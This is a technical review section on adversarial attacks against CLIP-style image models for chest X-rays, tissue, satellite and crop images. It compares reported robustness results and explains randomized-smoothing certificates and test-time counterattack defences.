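Ordinary training on medical or satellite images may widen the margins of a model's correct answers, but it does nothing to make the model's encoder less sensitive to small pixel changes.

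### Measuring accuracy when an X-ray has several findings

A chest X-ray can show pneumonia, an enlarged heart and a fracture at once, so choosing the closest prompt can't identify them all. CheXzero, a CLIP-style method for chest X-rays, compares the image with two prompts for each finding, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and converts the two cosine similarities into a score for that finding.

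Researchers then usually measure the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For one finding, this is the chance that a random X-ray with the finding scores higher than a random X-ray without it:

AUC = (1 / PN) Σᵢ Σⱼ [sᵢ > sⱼ].

Here i runs over the P X-rays with the finding and j over the N without it. The bracket is 1 if the first score is higher, 0 if it is lower and ½ if they are equal. The AUCs for the separate findings are then usually averaged.

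Suppose two X-rays with pneumonia score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair an X-ray with pneumonia with one without it. The X-ray with pneumonia scores higher in five of these pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. If an attack changes the scores to 0.5 and 0.2 for the X-rays with pneumonia and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 for the others, the X-ray with pneumonia scores higher in only two pairs, and the AUC falls to 0.33.

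A model that ignores the image has an AUC of 0.5, with or without an attack. An attack on a model that uses the image can push the AUC far below 0.5 by reversing the ranking. A model with an AUC of 0.5 under attack is useless for diagnosis, but the attack hasn't necessarily had its full effect.

In their survey of medical attacks and defences, Dong and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a fairly small conventional image classifier, on X-rays from ChestX-ray14, then attacked it with 20 steps of PGD and measured how far its AUC fell.

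| Training | Clean AUC | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.710 | 0.233 | 0.157 | 0.140 | 0.117 |
| Adversarial, at 4/255 | 0.736 | 0.659 | 0.602 | 0.517 | 0.304 |
| Adversarial, at 8/255 | 0.714 | 0.671 | 0.626 | 0.531 | 0.355 |

The model in the first row is fragile on the kind of image it was trained on, as were the medical classifiers that Ma and colleagues attacked. The other rows show that adversarial training can protect models against attacks on X-rays. This training even raised the clean AUC slightly, whereas adversarial fine-tuning on photographs usually makes CLIP worse on clean images. Dong and colleagues suggest that small perturbations act as extra training data for chest X-rays, because these images all have similar backgrounds and structures.

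### From one hospital's X-rays to another's

The survey also includes a zero-shot test. Dong and colleagues used TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE to adversarially fine-tune a version of CLIP, pretrained on radiology images, on MIMIC, a collection of chest X-rays and their written reports from a Boston hospital.

The models were then tested, without further training, on three other collections: ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health, CheXpert from Stanford and PadChest from a hospital in Spain. PadChest is the hardest because it has 192 findings, many of them rare.

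Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, report the same kind of test with two newer methods: their own, which is based on class hierarchies, and AoS, which aligns image and text features using many altered versions of each. The attack was 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. The table gives the clean AUC followed by the AUC under attack.

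| Method | Reported in | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | Both studies | 0.674 / 0.526 | 0.857 / 0.685 | 0.602 / 0.483 |
| PMG-AFT | Both studies | 0.692 / 0.538 | 0.850 / 0.688 | 0.619 / 0.495 |
| FARE | The survey | 0.702 / 0.541 | 0.866 / 0.694 | 0.627 / 0.505 |
| FARE | The 2026 study | 0.687 / 0.533 | 0.845 / 0.679 | 0.615 / 0.490 |
| AoS | The 2026 study | 0.718 / 0.572 | 0.883 / 0.719 | 0.643 / 0.531 |
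| Hierarchical method, one class tree | The 2026 study | 0.727 / 0.563 | 0.874 / 0.716 | 0.637 / 0.554 |
| Hierarchical method, two class trees | The 2026 study | 0.730 / 0.571 | 0.876 / 0.724 | 0.639 / 0.562 |

The CheXpert results are good evidence that robustness can transfer from one hospital's X-rays to another's. Every method stays well above chance (0.5) under attack and keeps 52% to 60% of its advantage over chance, compared with only 15% to 33% on ChestX-ray14.

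On PadChest, the three older methods score within 0.02 of chance. The survey's PadChest results don't support its conclusion that robustness "generalizes effectively to diverse biomedical databases". The hierarchical method scores higher, at 0.562, perhaps because training on groups of related findings helps when there are 192 findings. But a ranking that puts the right X-ray first only 56% of the time is of little use to a doctor.

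The models may also do worse when an attacker targets only one finding. If the attack raises the combined loss over all the findings, as attacks on this kind of task usually do, each finding gets only part of the perturbation budget. A clinic committing insurance fraud could use the whole budget on the one finding that triggers a payment.

### How far the X-ray results can be trusted

The two studies aren't independent. Junhao Dong is the lead author of both and of the paper that introduced AoS. The two studies report the same TeCoA and PMG-AFT results to three decimal places in all 12 cases, so these are almost certainly the same measurements.

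FARE's results differ by up to 0.021 between the survey and the 2026 study. It beats PMG-AFT in all six columns in the survey but loses to it in all six in the 2026 study. Many of the gaps between the older methods are no larger than 0.021, so the order of those methods isn't established. The hierarchical method's lead is also less consistent than its developers suggest, since AoS beats even the two-tree version in three of the six columns.

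Neither study includes the radiology model before adversarial fine-tuning, so neither directly measures how much robustness the fine-tuning added. The ResNet-18 result suggests that the gain is large, because an undefended model could fall far below 0.5, but ResNet-18 is a different network and was trained on a different task.

There is also no comparison with a model adversarially fine-tuned on everyday photographs and tested on these X-rays, so it isn't clear how much of the robustness depends on training on X-rays. The nearest comparison is the hierarchical method, which was fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on other specialised images. Using five class trees, it scored 51.7% on clean tissue patches from PCAM, where chance is 50%, and 36.8% under AutoAttack at 1/255. On EuroSAT's satellite tiles, it scored 30.9% on clean images and 17.7% under the same attack.

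The model's EuroSAT result is above chance and better than any that Xing and colleagues measured in their AdvFLYP study, but the model still misclassifies more than four in five satellite tiles under attack. Part of that advantage comes from a difference in the tests, since TeCoA scored 15.7% in this test and 13.1% in theirs.

The survey and Alhamoud and colleagues' hospital experiment both cover only X-rays, so neither shows whether robustness learned on X-rays would help with CT scans, skin lesions or tissue. The survey describes its test as one of robustness across "datasets (distributions) and modalities", but the training collection and all three test collections consist of chest X-rays.

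Training on a hospital's own labelled X-rays still gives better protection than transfer. On ChestX-ray14 at 1/255, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 models had AUCs of 0.659 and 0.671, compared with at most 0.572 for the zero-shot models. The ResNet-18 models were also trained against larger perturbations, which could account for some of the gap. A hospital with enough labelled images might therefore do better with a conventional classifier, but it would have to retrain the classifier whenever it wanted to add a finding.

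### Tissue models and a single-step attack

The tests on tissue images cover more models but use a weaker attack. Al Majzoub and colleagues built Histo-VL, a benchmark with more than five million image patches from 26 organs. They tested ordinary CLIP and six medical models, including PLIP, CONCH and BiomedCLIP, on tasks such as finding tumours and identifying tissue types. None of the models had a defence.

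Al Majzoub and colleagues attacked the models with FGSM, a single-step method, at perturbation sizes of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3. Accuracy barely changed at 0.01 but fell by up to 14 points at 0.1 and up to 20 points at 0.3, with the largest drops on tasks with many classes. PLIP, BiomedCLIP and QuiltNet, a tissue model trained partly on educational videos, were more robust than CONCH. They point out that all three were trained on online data.

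These drops are far too small to reflect the models' true robustness. Al Majzoub and colleagues don't say whether they measured the perturbation on pixel values from 0 to 1 or on the rescaled values that CLIP-style models take as input. A perturbation of 0.1 is about 26/255 on the first scale and about 7/255 on the second. On PCAM, one of Histo-VL's datasets, Dong, Zhang and colleagues reduced undefended CLIP to 0.08% accuracy with 20 steps of PGD at only 1/255.

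CONCH's balanced accuracy on one set of tissue images ranged from 39.8% to 66.5% across the ten prompt wordings, a larger difference than the biggest drop under the FGSM attack.

The ranking of the models is unreliable too. At large perturbation sizes, FGSM's single step can overshoot the images that would fool the model. In the survey by Dong and colleagues, an undefended classifier that graded retina photographs scored 9.2% under FGSM at 4/255 but 20.4% at 8/255. Allowing larger perturbations can't make a model safer, because the attacker could still use smaller ones.

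An undefended model can even score higher than a defended one under FGSM. The next table compares two ResNet-18 skin lesion classifiers from the same survey, attacked at 8/255. One was trained normally and the other with TRADES, a form of adversarial training.

| Two-class skin-lesion classifier | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.5% | 12.8% | 1.6% |
| TRADES | 33.1% | 21.5% | 18.9% |

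Comparisons between undefended models can also depend on the attack used. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Wang, Jia and colleagues found that one version of CLIP scored ten points higher than another under FGSM, but iterated attacks reduced both to zero.

CONCH's larger drops could also have other causes. It was one of the more accurate models on clean images, so it had more accuracy to lose. Histo-VL also tests some models on images 224 pixels wide and others on images 448 pixels wide, and the larger size lets an attacker change four times as many values under the same per-pixel limit.

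Histo-VL's general finding that these models lack robustness would hold under a stronger attack, which could only lower the scores. Its finding that training on online data makes them more robust still needs to be tested with PGD or AutoAttack. Other researchers have attacked pathology models with universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a model on many images, but that is a different kind of test.

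### Training only the classifier

Another way to adapt CLIP to medicine is to keep its image encoder and train only the part that chooses the class. Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Secure yet fragile* with federated learning, in which several hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patients' images. Five simulated hospitals each trained on their own images, and a central server combined the results.

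The models Fime and colleagues tested are not zero-shot classifiers because they were trained on the classes in the test. The paper describes both a comparison with text prompts and a trained classification layer, so it is unclear how much the final prediction depends on matching images to text. The experiment is still useful because it uses OpenAI's original image encoder with fixed weights. The table shows the most accurate version of their model, which averages the hospitals' updates.

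| Images | Clean, before training | Clean, after training | FGSM at 0.01 | PGD at 0.01 | PGD at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs in CT scans | 4.5% | 90.1% | 66.3% | 77.0% | 49.1% |
| Colorectal tissue | 11.7% | 84.7% | 28.5% | 37.8% | 12.4% |
| Kidney cells | 23.8% | 59.0% | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Training made the model much more accurate on colorectal tissue, but small pixel changes could still mislead its encoder. Even the weakest attacks removed more than half of that accuracy.

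The true robustness is probably lower than these figures. PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM, but it did less on the CT scans and colorectal tissue, probably because its steps were too small. Ten steps of 0.0006 can change a pixel by at most 0.006, which is less than the budget of 0.01. At the strongest setting, ten steps of 0.003 can change a pixel by at most 0.03, while the budget is 0.05. The CT classifier may therefore appear robust largely because PGD could not use its full budget.

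Medical chat models, which write an answer instead of choosing the closest prompt, show a similar pattern. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that models with ordinary medical fine-tuning fell to about 25% accuracy under PGD, while adversarially fine-tuned models stayed much more accurate.

### Satellite and crop models remain untested

No preprint seems to report a standard white-box test (PGD or AutoAttack) of RemoteCLIP, GeoRSCLIP (another CLIP-style model for satellite images) or any CLIP model trained for agriculture. Recent studies of attacks on satellite vision-language models have tested other things. *GeoThreat* (2026), for example, uses transfer attacks against chat models that interpret satellite images. *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) still lists reliable classification under attack as an open problem and calls for tests designed for satellite images.

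Researchers could run the existing EuroSAT attacks on RemoteCLIP with few changes, because it uses the same kind of prompts as CLIP. Its accuracy would probably fall to nearly zero, since neither its training data nor its training method protects it against adversarial perturbations.

A more informative experiment would be to adversarially fine-tune RemoteCLIP on satellite images from some regions and test it on images from others, as the X-ray studies did with hospitals. Running the same test on a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet would supply the comparison missing from those studies. For crops, the equivalent would be to train on photographs from some farms and test on those from others.

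## Defences that come with a proof

When an attack fails, either the defence is robust or the attack was too weak. Randomized smoothing avoids this ambiguity by proving that no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 size changes a classifier's answer for a given image. For zero-shot CLIP on leaves, satellite tiles and skin lesions, however, proofs at an ℓ2 size of 0.5 cover only 4% to 11% of images, about what a classifier that ignored the image could achieve. A model trained on tissue images does considerably better on tissue.

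### A vote among noisy copies

Researchers first tried to verify networks by working out every output that a perturbed input could produce. By 2019, exact methods of this kind had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 internal values. That year, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a guarantee that works for a network of any size and needs only the network's answers to noisy copies of the image.

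Let f be the original classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f chooses most often when random noise is added to the image:

g(x) = arg max over c of P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise η is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and is independent for every pixel value. It is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.25, a typical pixel value moves by dozens of brightness steps, and the noise on a full-size image has an ℓ2 norm of about 97, nearly 200 times a perturbation budget of 0.5.

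If f gives the winning class to a share p of the noisy copies, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change g's answer. Φ(u) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below u, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For example, Φ(1) is 84.1% and Φ(2) is 97.7%.

The proof asks how much damage a perturbation δ could do to the vote. Adding δ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The worst possible classifier with the same vote share p has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with the losing class on the far side, so that every bit of movement costs votes. Even for that classifier, the winning class keeps a share of

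Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

The winning class's share of the votes is guaranteed to stay above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Suppose σ is 0.25 and the winning class starts with 97.7% of the votes (p = 0.977). A perturbation of size 0.25 can reduce its share to 84.1% at most, and one of size 0.5 can reduce it to 50%, so the certified radius is 0.5.

| Share of noisy copies won | Radius at σ = 0.25 | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
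|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 84.1% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 97.7% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.58 | 1.16 |

Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius anyone can guarantee from vote shares alone. For any larger perturbation, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can classify infinitely many noisy copies, so p has to be estimated. The standard procedure has four steps:

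1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate.
2. Classify a fresh set of copies, typically 10,000 or 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate. Reusing the first set would bias the count upwards.
3. Compute a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above 50%, return the candidate and its radius. Otherwise abstain.

If 9,800 of 10,000 copies get the same answer, for instance, the lower limit is about 97.5%, which gives a certified radius of 0.49 at σ = 0.25. About 20 more votes for that answer would raise the radius to 0.5.

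The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower limit is 99.93%, so the radius cannot exceed 3.2σ, which is 0.8 at σ = 0.25 and 1.6 at σ = 0.5.

The certificates are therefore statistical. Each has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so 500 certified images should include, on average, fewer than one false certificate.

### Why an unsure model gets small certificates

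A model that barely recognises an image type may still put the right class first, but the formula gives a large radius only when that class wins the vote by a wide margin. At σ = 0.25, a class with 60% of the votes gets a radius of 0.06, an eighth of the radius it would get with 97.7%.

Tasks with many classes have a further problem. Suppose a leaf's correct disease gets 45% of the votes and the runner-up among the 38 classes gets 20%. The smoothed classifier is right, but the standard procedure abstains because no class has a majority. A fuller version of the theorem uses both shares,

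R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

where p_A is the winner's share and p_B the runner-up's. It would give this leaf a radius of 0.09 at σ = 0.25, which is still very small.

Adding more noise lowers the vote share needed for a given radius, for example from 97.7% to 84.1% at radius 0.5. But it also hides more of the image, which usually splits the vote. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet pictures to handle the noise. Its certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0, and the extra noise needed for the larger radius lowered its clean accuracy from 67% to 44%.

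CLIP had no such training. When Choi and colleagues smoothed it without other changes, at the noise level they used for a budget of 0.5, its clean accuracy fell from 42.6% to 16.6% on satellite tiles, from 27.3% to 14.3% on skin lesions and from 20.9% to 7.1% on leaves.

Radar images can tolerate even less noise. In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026), a smoothed classifier of radar images had a clean accuracy of 99.45% at σ = 0.002, 28.91% at 0.01 and 20.00% at 0.02. At σ = 0.002, with 10,000 noisy copies, it could not certify a radius above 0.0064.

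### Removing the noise before classification

Denoised smoothing passes each noisy picture through a denoiser before the classifier sees it. The theorem makes no assumptions about f, so f can be the denoiser and classifier together. A poor denoiser leads to fewer certificates but cannot make a certificate false.

Diffusion models are natural denoisers because they generate pictures by removing noise step by step. As *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes the procedure, each noisy copy goes through three stages: adding the noise, removing it with the diffusion model, and classifying the result. A diffusion model has to know how much noise a picture contains. Its training mixes pictures and noise in the form √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise, so the right setting for smoothing noise of size σ is the one where

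σ² = (1 − α) / α.

Diffusion models usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles σ. A σ of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale therefore becomes 0.5, and solving 0.5² = (1 − α)/α gives α = 0.8.

Earlier versions used a diffusion model trained on the same kind of images as the task. Choi and colleagues used DeepFloyd-IF, a general text-to-image model, so that they would need no images from the task. They chose the part that enlarges small pictures, reasoning that it would preserve a picture's content rather than invent new content. They could not use models such as Stable Diffusion because these work on a compressed version of the picture rather than its pixels.

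They then adapted both models to the task using only its class names:

1. DeepFloyd-IF generates one picture for each class from its name.
2. Further training on these pictures adapts the denoiser. The loss rewards it for restoring them in a form that CLIP classifies correctly.
3. CLIP's two encoders then train on the denoised pictures, which look slightly different from ordinary ones.

On ImageNet, these steps raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 29.6% to 34.2%. Smoothing CLIP without a denoiser certified only 9.8%.

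### Tested and proven accuracy on leaves, satellite tiles and skin

The table gives the results for the adapted models. Clean accuracy differs between the two budgets because Choi and colleagues used σ = 0.25 for the smaller one and σ = 0.5 for the larger.

| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary sets (average) | 0.5 | 69.6% | 53.7% | 44.5% |
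| CropDiseases | 0.5 | 20.3% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| EuroSAT | 0.5 | 45.2% | 29.0% | 11.0% |
| ISIC | 0.5 | 35.7% | 17.6% | 5.8% |
| Eight ordinary sets (average) | 1.0 | 68.5% | 45.0% | 31.4% |
| CropDiseases | 1.0 | 15.8% | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| EuroSAT | 1.0 | 44.8% | 28.2% | 5.0% |
| ISIC | 1.0 | 26.3% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

This defence is much more accurate under attack than TeCoA, which scored between 0.6% and 4.2% on the three specialised sets at the smaller budget. At that budget, the defence also keeps most of CLIP's clean accuracy, and on skin lesions it does better than undefended CLIP.

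The certified figures are far less encouraging. A classifier that always answered "forest" would have a certified accuracy of 11.1% on satellite tiles at any radius. The proofs don't establish that CLIP does better than this under attack, although the attack results suggest that it does.

Low clean accuracy is only part of the reason. On satellite tiles, the correct class provably won a majority of the noisy copies for 39.0% of images, but the majority was large enough to certify radius 0.5 for only 11.0%. That is 28% of the images with a provable correct majority, compared with 67% on the ordinary sets, 26% on leaves and 17% on skin lesions. Even when CLIP classifies these specialist images correctly, the vote is usually closer than on ordinary images. This is consistent with CLIP's correct answers having smaller margins on unfamiliar images, although a denoiser that restores such images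 poorly would have the same effect.

The smoothed classifier's true robust accuracy should lie between the certified figure and what the strongest possible attack would leave. For satellite tiles at 0.5, about 55 of 500 have a proof and about 145 survived the attack, so the status of the other 90 is unknown. Several things contribute to the gap:

- The proof allows for the worst classifier consistent with the votes, and a real network is rarely that bad in every direction.
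- The attack may have missed perturbations that work, because following gradients through random noise is difficult and Choi and colleagues did not run AutoAttack.
- The certificate relies on a cautious estimate of the vote, so it can miss images that only just qualify.

The satellite results give some reason to suspect that the attack was weak. Doubling the budget lowered accuracy under attack by less than one point, while certified accuracy fell by more than half. The heavier noise at the larger budget may have provided real protection, or it may only have made this attack less effective.

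The tested score also depends on how many noisy copies vote. On ImageNet at a budget of 1.0, raising the number of copies from 25 to 400 increased accuracy under attack from 26.0% to 35.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 58.0% to 54.2%. With few copies, a close vote is inconclusive and the classifier abstains. Choi and colleagues resolve abstentions on clean images by using the unsmoothed classifier's prediction, which improves clean accuracy, but an abstention under attack presumably counts as an error.

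### The generator and the computing bill

DeepFloyd-IF has to restore a noisy picture and draw each class from its name, and both tasks are harder for specialised images. A denoiser whose training images of leaves were mainly garden photographs might smooth away the small spots that distinguish two diseases. A generated picture of the wrong lesion would train CLIP to associate the class name with the wrong features.

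It isn't clear how often this happened, because Choi and colleagues measured the benefit of adaptation separately on ImageNet and on sets of everyday objects, scenes and food, but not on the three specialised sets. Compared with undefended CLIP, clean accuracy at the smaller budget rose by 8.4 points on skin lesions and 2.6 points on satellite tiles, but fell slightly on leaves. The generated pictures therefore probably helped somewhat on skin lesions and satellite tiles.

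The classifier also has to handle the differences between denoised and real images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains classifiers to do this, but it tests certified robustness only on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Certification is slow. Certifying one image with 10,000 noisy copies took about four minutes on four high-end graphics processors. At that rate, certifying all 27,000 EuroSAT tiles would take 75 days. A prediction from 100 copies took 1.4 seconds but has no certified radius. Purification, which cleans an image but provides no certificate, takes even less computation.

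In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies can be enough with little loss. This would make certification practical for much larger models, but using fewer copies also lowers the largest radius that can be certified. With 100 copies and 99.9% confidence, that maximum falls from 3.2σ to 1.5σ, so σ = 0.25 could no longer certify a radius of 0.5.

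### Adapting the prompts of medical models

A cheaper way to cope with noise is to change the text. Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *PromptSmooth*, keep both encoders of a medical model fixed and replace the words around each class name, such as "An H&E image patch of" (H&E is a tissue stain), with learned embeddings. There are two versions, which can also work together:

- The few-shot version learns its prompts in advance from 16 labelled images per class, with noise added.
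- The zero-shot version learns its prompts from the test image itself. It makes 100 noisy copies and takes one gradient step that lowers the entropy of the average prediction. Entropy is −Σ q log q over the class probabilities q, and it is low when nearly all the probability is on one class.

They tested PLIP and Quilt on tissue images and MedCLIP on chest X-rays, using six datasets in all. The next table covers PLIP on KatherColon, a nine-class set of colon tissue images. Each cell gives certified accuracy, then the clean accuracy of the same smoothed model.

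| Method | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing alone | 49.4% / 56.6% | 20.8% / 28.9% | 11.0% / 11.0% | 11.0% / 11.0% |
| Specially trained denoiser | 48.2% / 55.0% | 31.0% / 45.2% | 17.4% / 26.2% | 14.6% / 26.2% |
| Diffusion denoiser | 57.0% / 58.0% | 41.0% / 53.0% | 26.0% / 53.0% | 16.0% / 53.0% |
| Few-shot prompts | 78.2% / 81.2% | 52.2% / 75.6% | 26.4% / 50.4% | 17.6% / 50.4% |
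| Zero-shot prompts | 53.4% / 57.6% | 29.0% / 30.2% | 28.6% / 30.2% | 27.4% / 30.2% |
| Both kinds of prompts | 81.8% / 82.0% | 74.8% / 76.6% | 48.4% / 54.0% | 45.6% / 54.0% |

The 11.0% scores in the first row show that a certificate can mean very little. With nine classes, a model that gives every image the same answer would score about 11%. PLIP most likely does this under heavy noise, which would make its answers provably stable.

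The diffusion and few-shot results at radius 0.5 are much better than chance and than CLIP's certified results on satellite tiles, leaves and skin. PLIP's training on tissue probably helps by making the votes more lopsided, though some of the test images could have been in its training data. Of the two, only the diffusion method needs no labelled examples. The diffusion scores are all whole percentages, which suggests they come from 100 images rather than the 500 used elsewhere. If so, the 41.0% is uncertain by about ten points either way.

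The last two rows, which include the best results in the table, have a more serious problem. The theorem applies to one fixed classifier, but zero-shot prompts depend on the image. The procedure learns a prompt from image x and then certifies that this prompt would give the same answer for every image near x. If an attacker submits a nearby image, the procedure learns a new prompt from it, which the proof doesn't cover.

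The entropy step could also produce large radii without making the model robust. It pushes all the noisy copies of an image towards one confident answer, right or wrong, and a near-unanimous vote gives a large radius. This may be why certified accuracy with zero-shot prompts stays within three points of clean accuracy from radius 0.5 to 1.5. An attack on the whole procedure, including the prompt step, would test the claimed robustness, but Hussein and colleagues report only clean and certified accuracy. They could repair the proof by learning a separate prompt for each of the 10,000 noisy copies, since f could then include the learning step. However, this would remove most of the saving in computation.

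Few-shot prompts don't have this gap because they are fixed before any test image arrives. They do need labelled images, so the result is not strictly zero-shot.

The chest X-ray results are not very informative about robustness. At radius 0.5, MedCLIP with few-shot prompts had a certified accuracy of 47.6% on a two-class COVID set and 27.0% on a three-class pneumonia set. If the classes are evenly represented, a classifier that always gave the same answer would score 50% and 33%. The diffusion denoiser did far worse, at 6.0% and 12.0%, possibly because the diffusion model was a poor match for X-rays.

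Learning prompts is fast. Hussein and colleagues report 40 seconds of training and 1.9 seconds to certify an image, compared with 4 minutes and 40 seconds per image for the diffusion denoiser. The specially trained denoiser took almost nine hours to train. In a separate test, starting zero-shot prompts from "An H&E noisy image patch of" instead of "An H&E image patch of" raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 31.0% to 35.0%.

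### Certified medical work since 2024

*SafeMed-R1*, the medical question-answering system, applies the same formula to written answers. The smoothed model answers a question many times with different noise on the image and returns the most common answer. The paper describes this as a certified defence, but it reports no certified radii or certified accuracy, and it lists the heavy computation still needed to certify large models as a limitation.

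It does report 84.45% accuracy under PGD for the best adversarially trained model, on questions about eight kinds of medical image. The attack looks weak, because general-purpose chat models with no defence kept 52% to 60% accuracy under it. A stronger attack might reduce the best model's accuracy.

*CalCErt* (2026) instead certifies the calibration of medical classifiers, which is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Calibration matters if a hospital sends only low-confidence scans to a doctor, because an attack could change the confidence without changing the answer. The paper cites earlier studies that certified the outlining of organs and other structures, or that used diffusion models and prompts to make medical systems more tolerant of noise.

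For zero-shot classification of satellite or crop images, no certified results seem to have appeared since those of Choi and colleagues.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. A model that mistakes a melanoma for a mole can have a large certified radius for that mistake. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but computing it requires the true labels, which a clinic doesn't have for a new patient.

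A certificate can still help when a file may have been altered. If an insurer certifies a submitted scan at radius 0.5, any original within that distance would have received the same answer, so a clinic that altered the scan by less than 0.5 did not change the result.

These defences guarantee nothing beyond the certified radius, and the radii here are small. An ℓ∞ attack at 1/255, the smallest budget in the common white-box tests, can reach an ℓ2 norm of 1.52 on a full-size image. None of the radii in the tables above, including PromptSmooth's largest of 1.5, covers all such attacks.

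Hussein and colleagues told PromptSmooth's reviewers that the method gives robustness against "any norm-based adversarial attack", but the theorem they cite covers only ℓ2 perturbations within the radius. One senior reviewer recommended rejecting the paper, partly because attackers don't have to stay within an ℓ2 limit.

An attacker may also be satisfied if the classifier gives no answer. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation just inside the certified radius can bring the vote so close to a tie that a classifier using a limited number of copies abstains. The proof still holds, because the right class would win a vote over unlimited copies, but someone has to examine the image by hand.

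Finally, smoothing covers only changes to pixel values up to a certain total size. A slight rotation or a different microscope stain can easily exceed that size. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. One alternative is to certify against more meaningful changes. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* uses text prompts to define changes in shape, size or style and checks how far each can go before the model's answer changes.

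## Defences applied when an image is classified

A test-time defence acts on each image when it is classified and needs no adversarial training. This is appealing for specialised images because there are few labelled examples to train on, and fine-tuning on photographs greatly reduces CLIP's accuracy on satellite tiles. The best recent methods keep nearly all of CLIP's clean accuracy on EuroSAT and still score about 40% there under standard attacks, far above chance. But most of those attacks were not designed to overcome the defence, and none of the methods has shown convincing robustness on tissue images.

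### TTC: attacking the attacked image

Xing, Zhao and Sebe introduced test-time counterattacks (TTC) in March 2025. They had noticed that a little random noise moved the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one, which they called "false stability". Stronger noise moved the attacked image's embedding disproportionately far.

TTC measures stability as the distance the embedding moves, divided by its original length:

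τ = ‖φ(x + n) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖,

where n is random noise. Suppose noise moves the made-up forest tile's embedding from (2, 1, 2) to (2, 0.5, 2). The distance is 0.5 and the original length is 3, so τ is 0.17. TTC treats any value below 0.2 as suspicious.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to every pixel value and compute τ.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, classify the noisy image and stop.
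3. Otherwise, take a few gradient steps that push the embedding as far as possible from where it started, with a total change of at most 4/255 per value.
4. Average the perturbations from all the steps, giving later ones much more weight, add the result to the image and classify it.

The third step is PGD without a label, so TTC can't target the correct class and relies on a strong push in any effective direction to undo the attack.

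Xing, Zhao and Sebe observed false stability on all 16 datasets they measured. They argue that it occurs because an attack has already followed the encoder's steepest direction, and random noise barely points in that direction. This explanation is incomplete, because random noise barely points in the steepest direction for a clean image either.

The table gives TTC's results on ViT-B/32 under ten-step PGD. The ordinary datasets are the 14 that remain in the standard suite when EuroSAT and PCAM are excluded.

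| Images | CLIP, clean | TTC, clean | TTC, attacked at 1/255 | TTC, attacked at 4/255 | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 ordinary sets (average) | 63.5% | 60.7% | 40.1% | 19.2% | Varies |
| EuroSAT | 42.6% | 53.2% | 12.2% | 13.6% | About 11% |
| PCAM | 52.0% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 47.4% | 50% |

Under attacks with a perturbation size of 1/255, TTC keeps about two thirds of its clean accuracy on ordinary images, but its accuracy falls almost to chance on satellite images. On tissue images, its accuracy is close to chance with or without an attack.

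The 4/255 results also depend on knowing the attack budget, which a real defender would not know. Xing, Zhao and Sebe used two counterattack steps against the smaller budget and five against the larger one, and using five steps lowers clean accuracy on the ordinary sets to 56.4%.

Random noise alone produces the full rise in clean accuracy on EuroSAT, from 42.6% to 53.2%, so the counterattack probably almost never started on clean tiles.

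TTC fails on attacked tiles partly because of its threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 makes TTC counterattack more images, which lifts accuracy under attack from 12.2% to 23.4% on EuroSAT but only from 38.4% to 40.9% on ImageNet. It also lowers average clean accuracy across the 16 datasets from 59.8% to 47.8%. Accuracy under attack rises most on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, EuroSAT and STL-10, which all contain small images that CLIP has to enlarge. Low resolution may therefore matter more than the subject of the images.

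### Later methods

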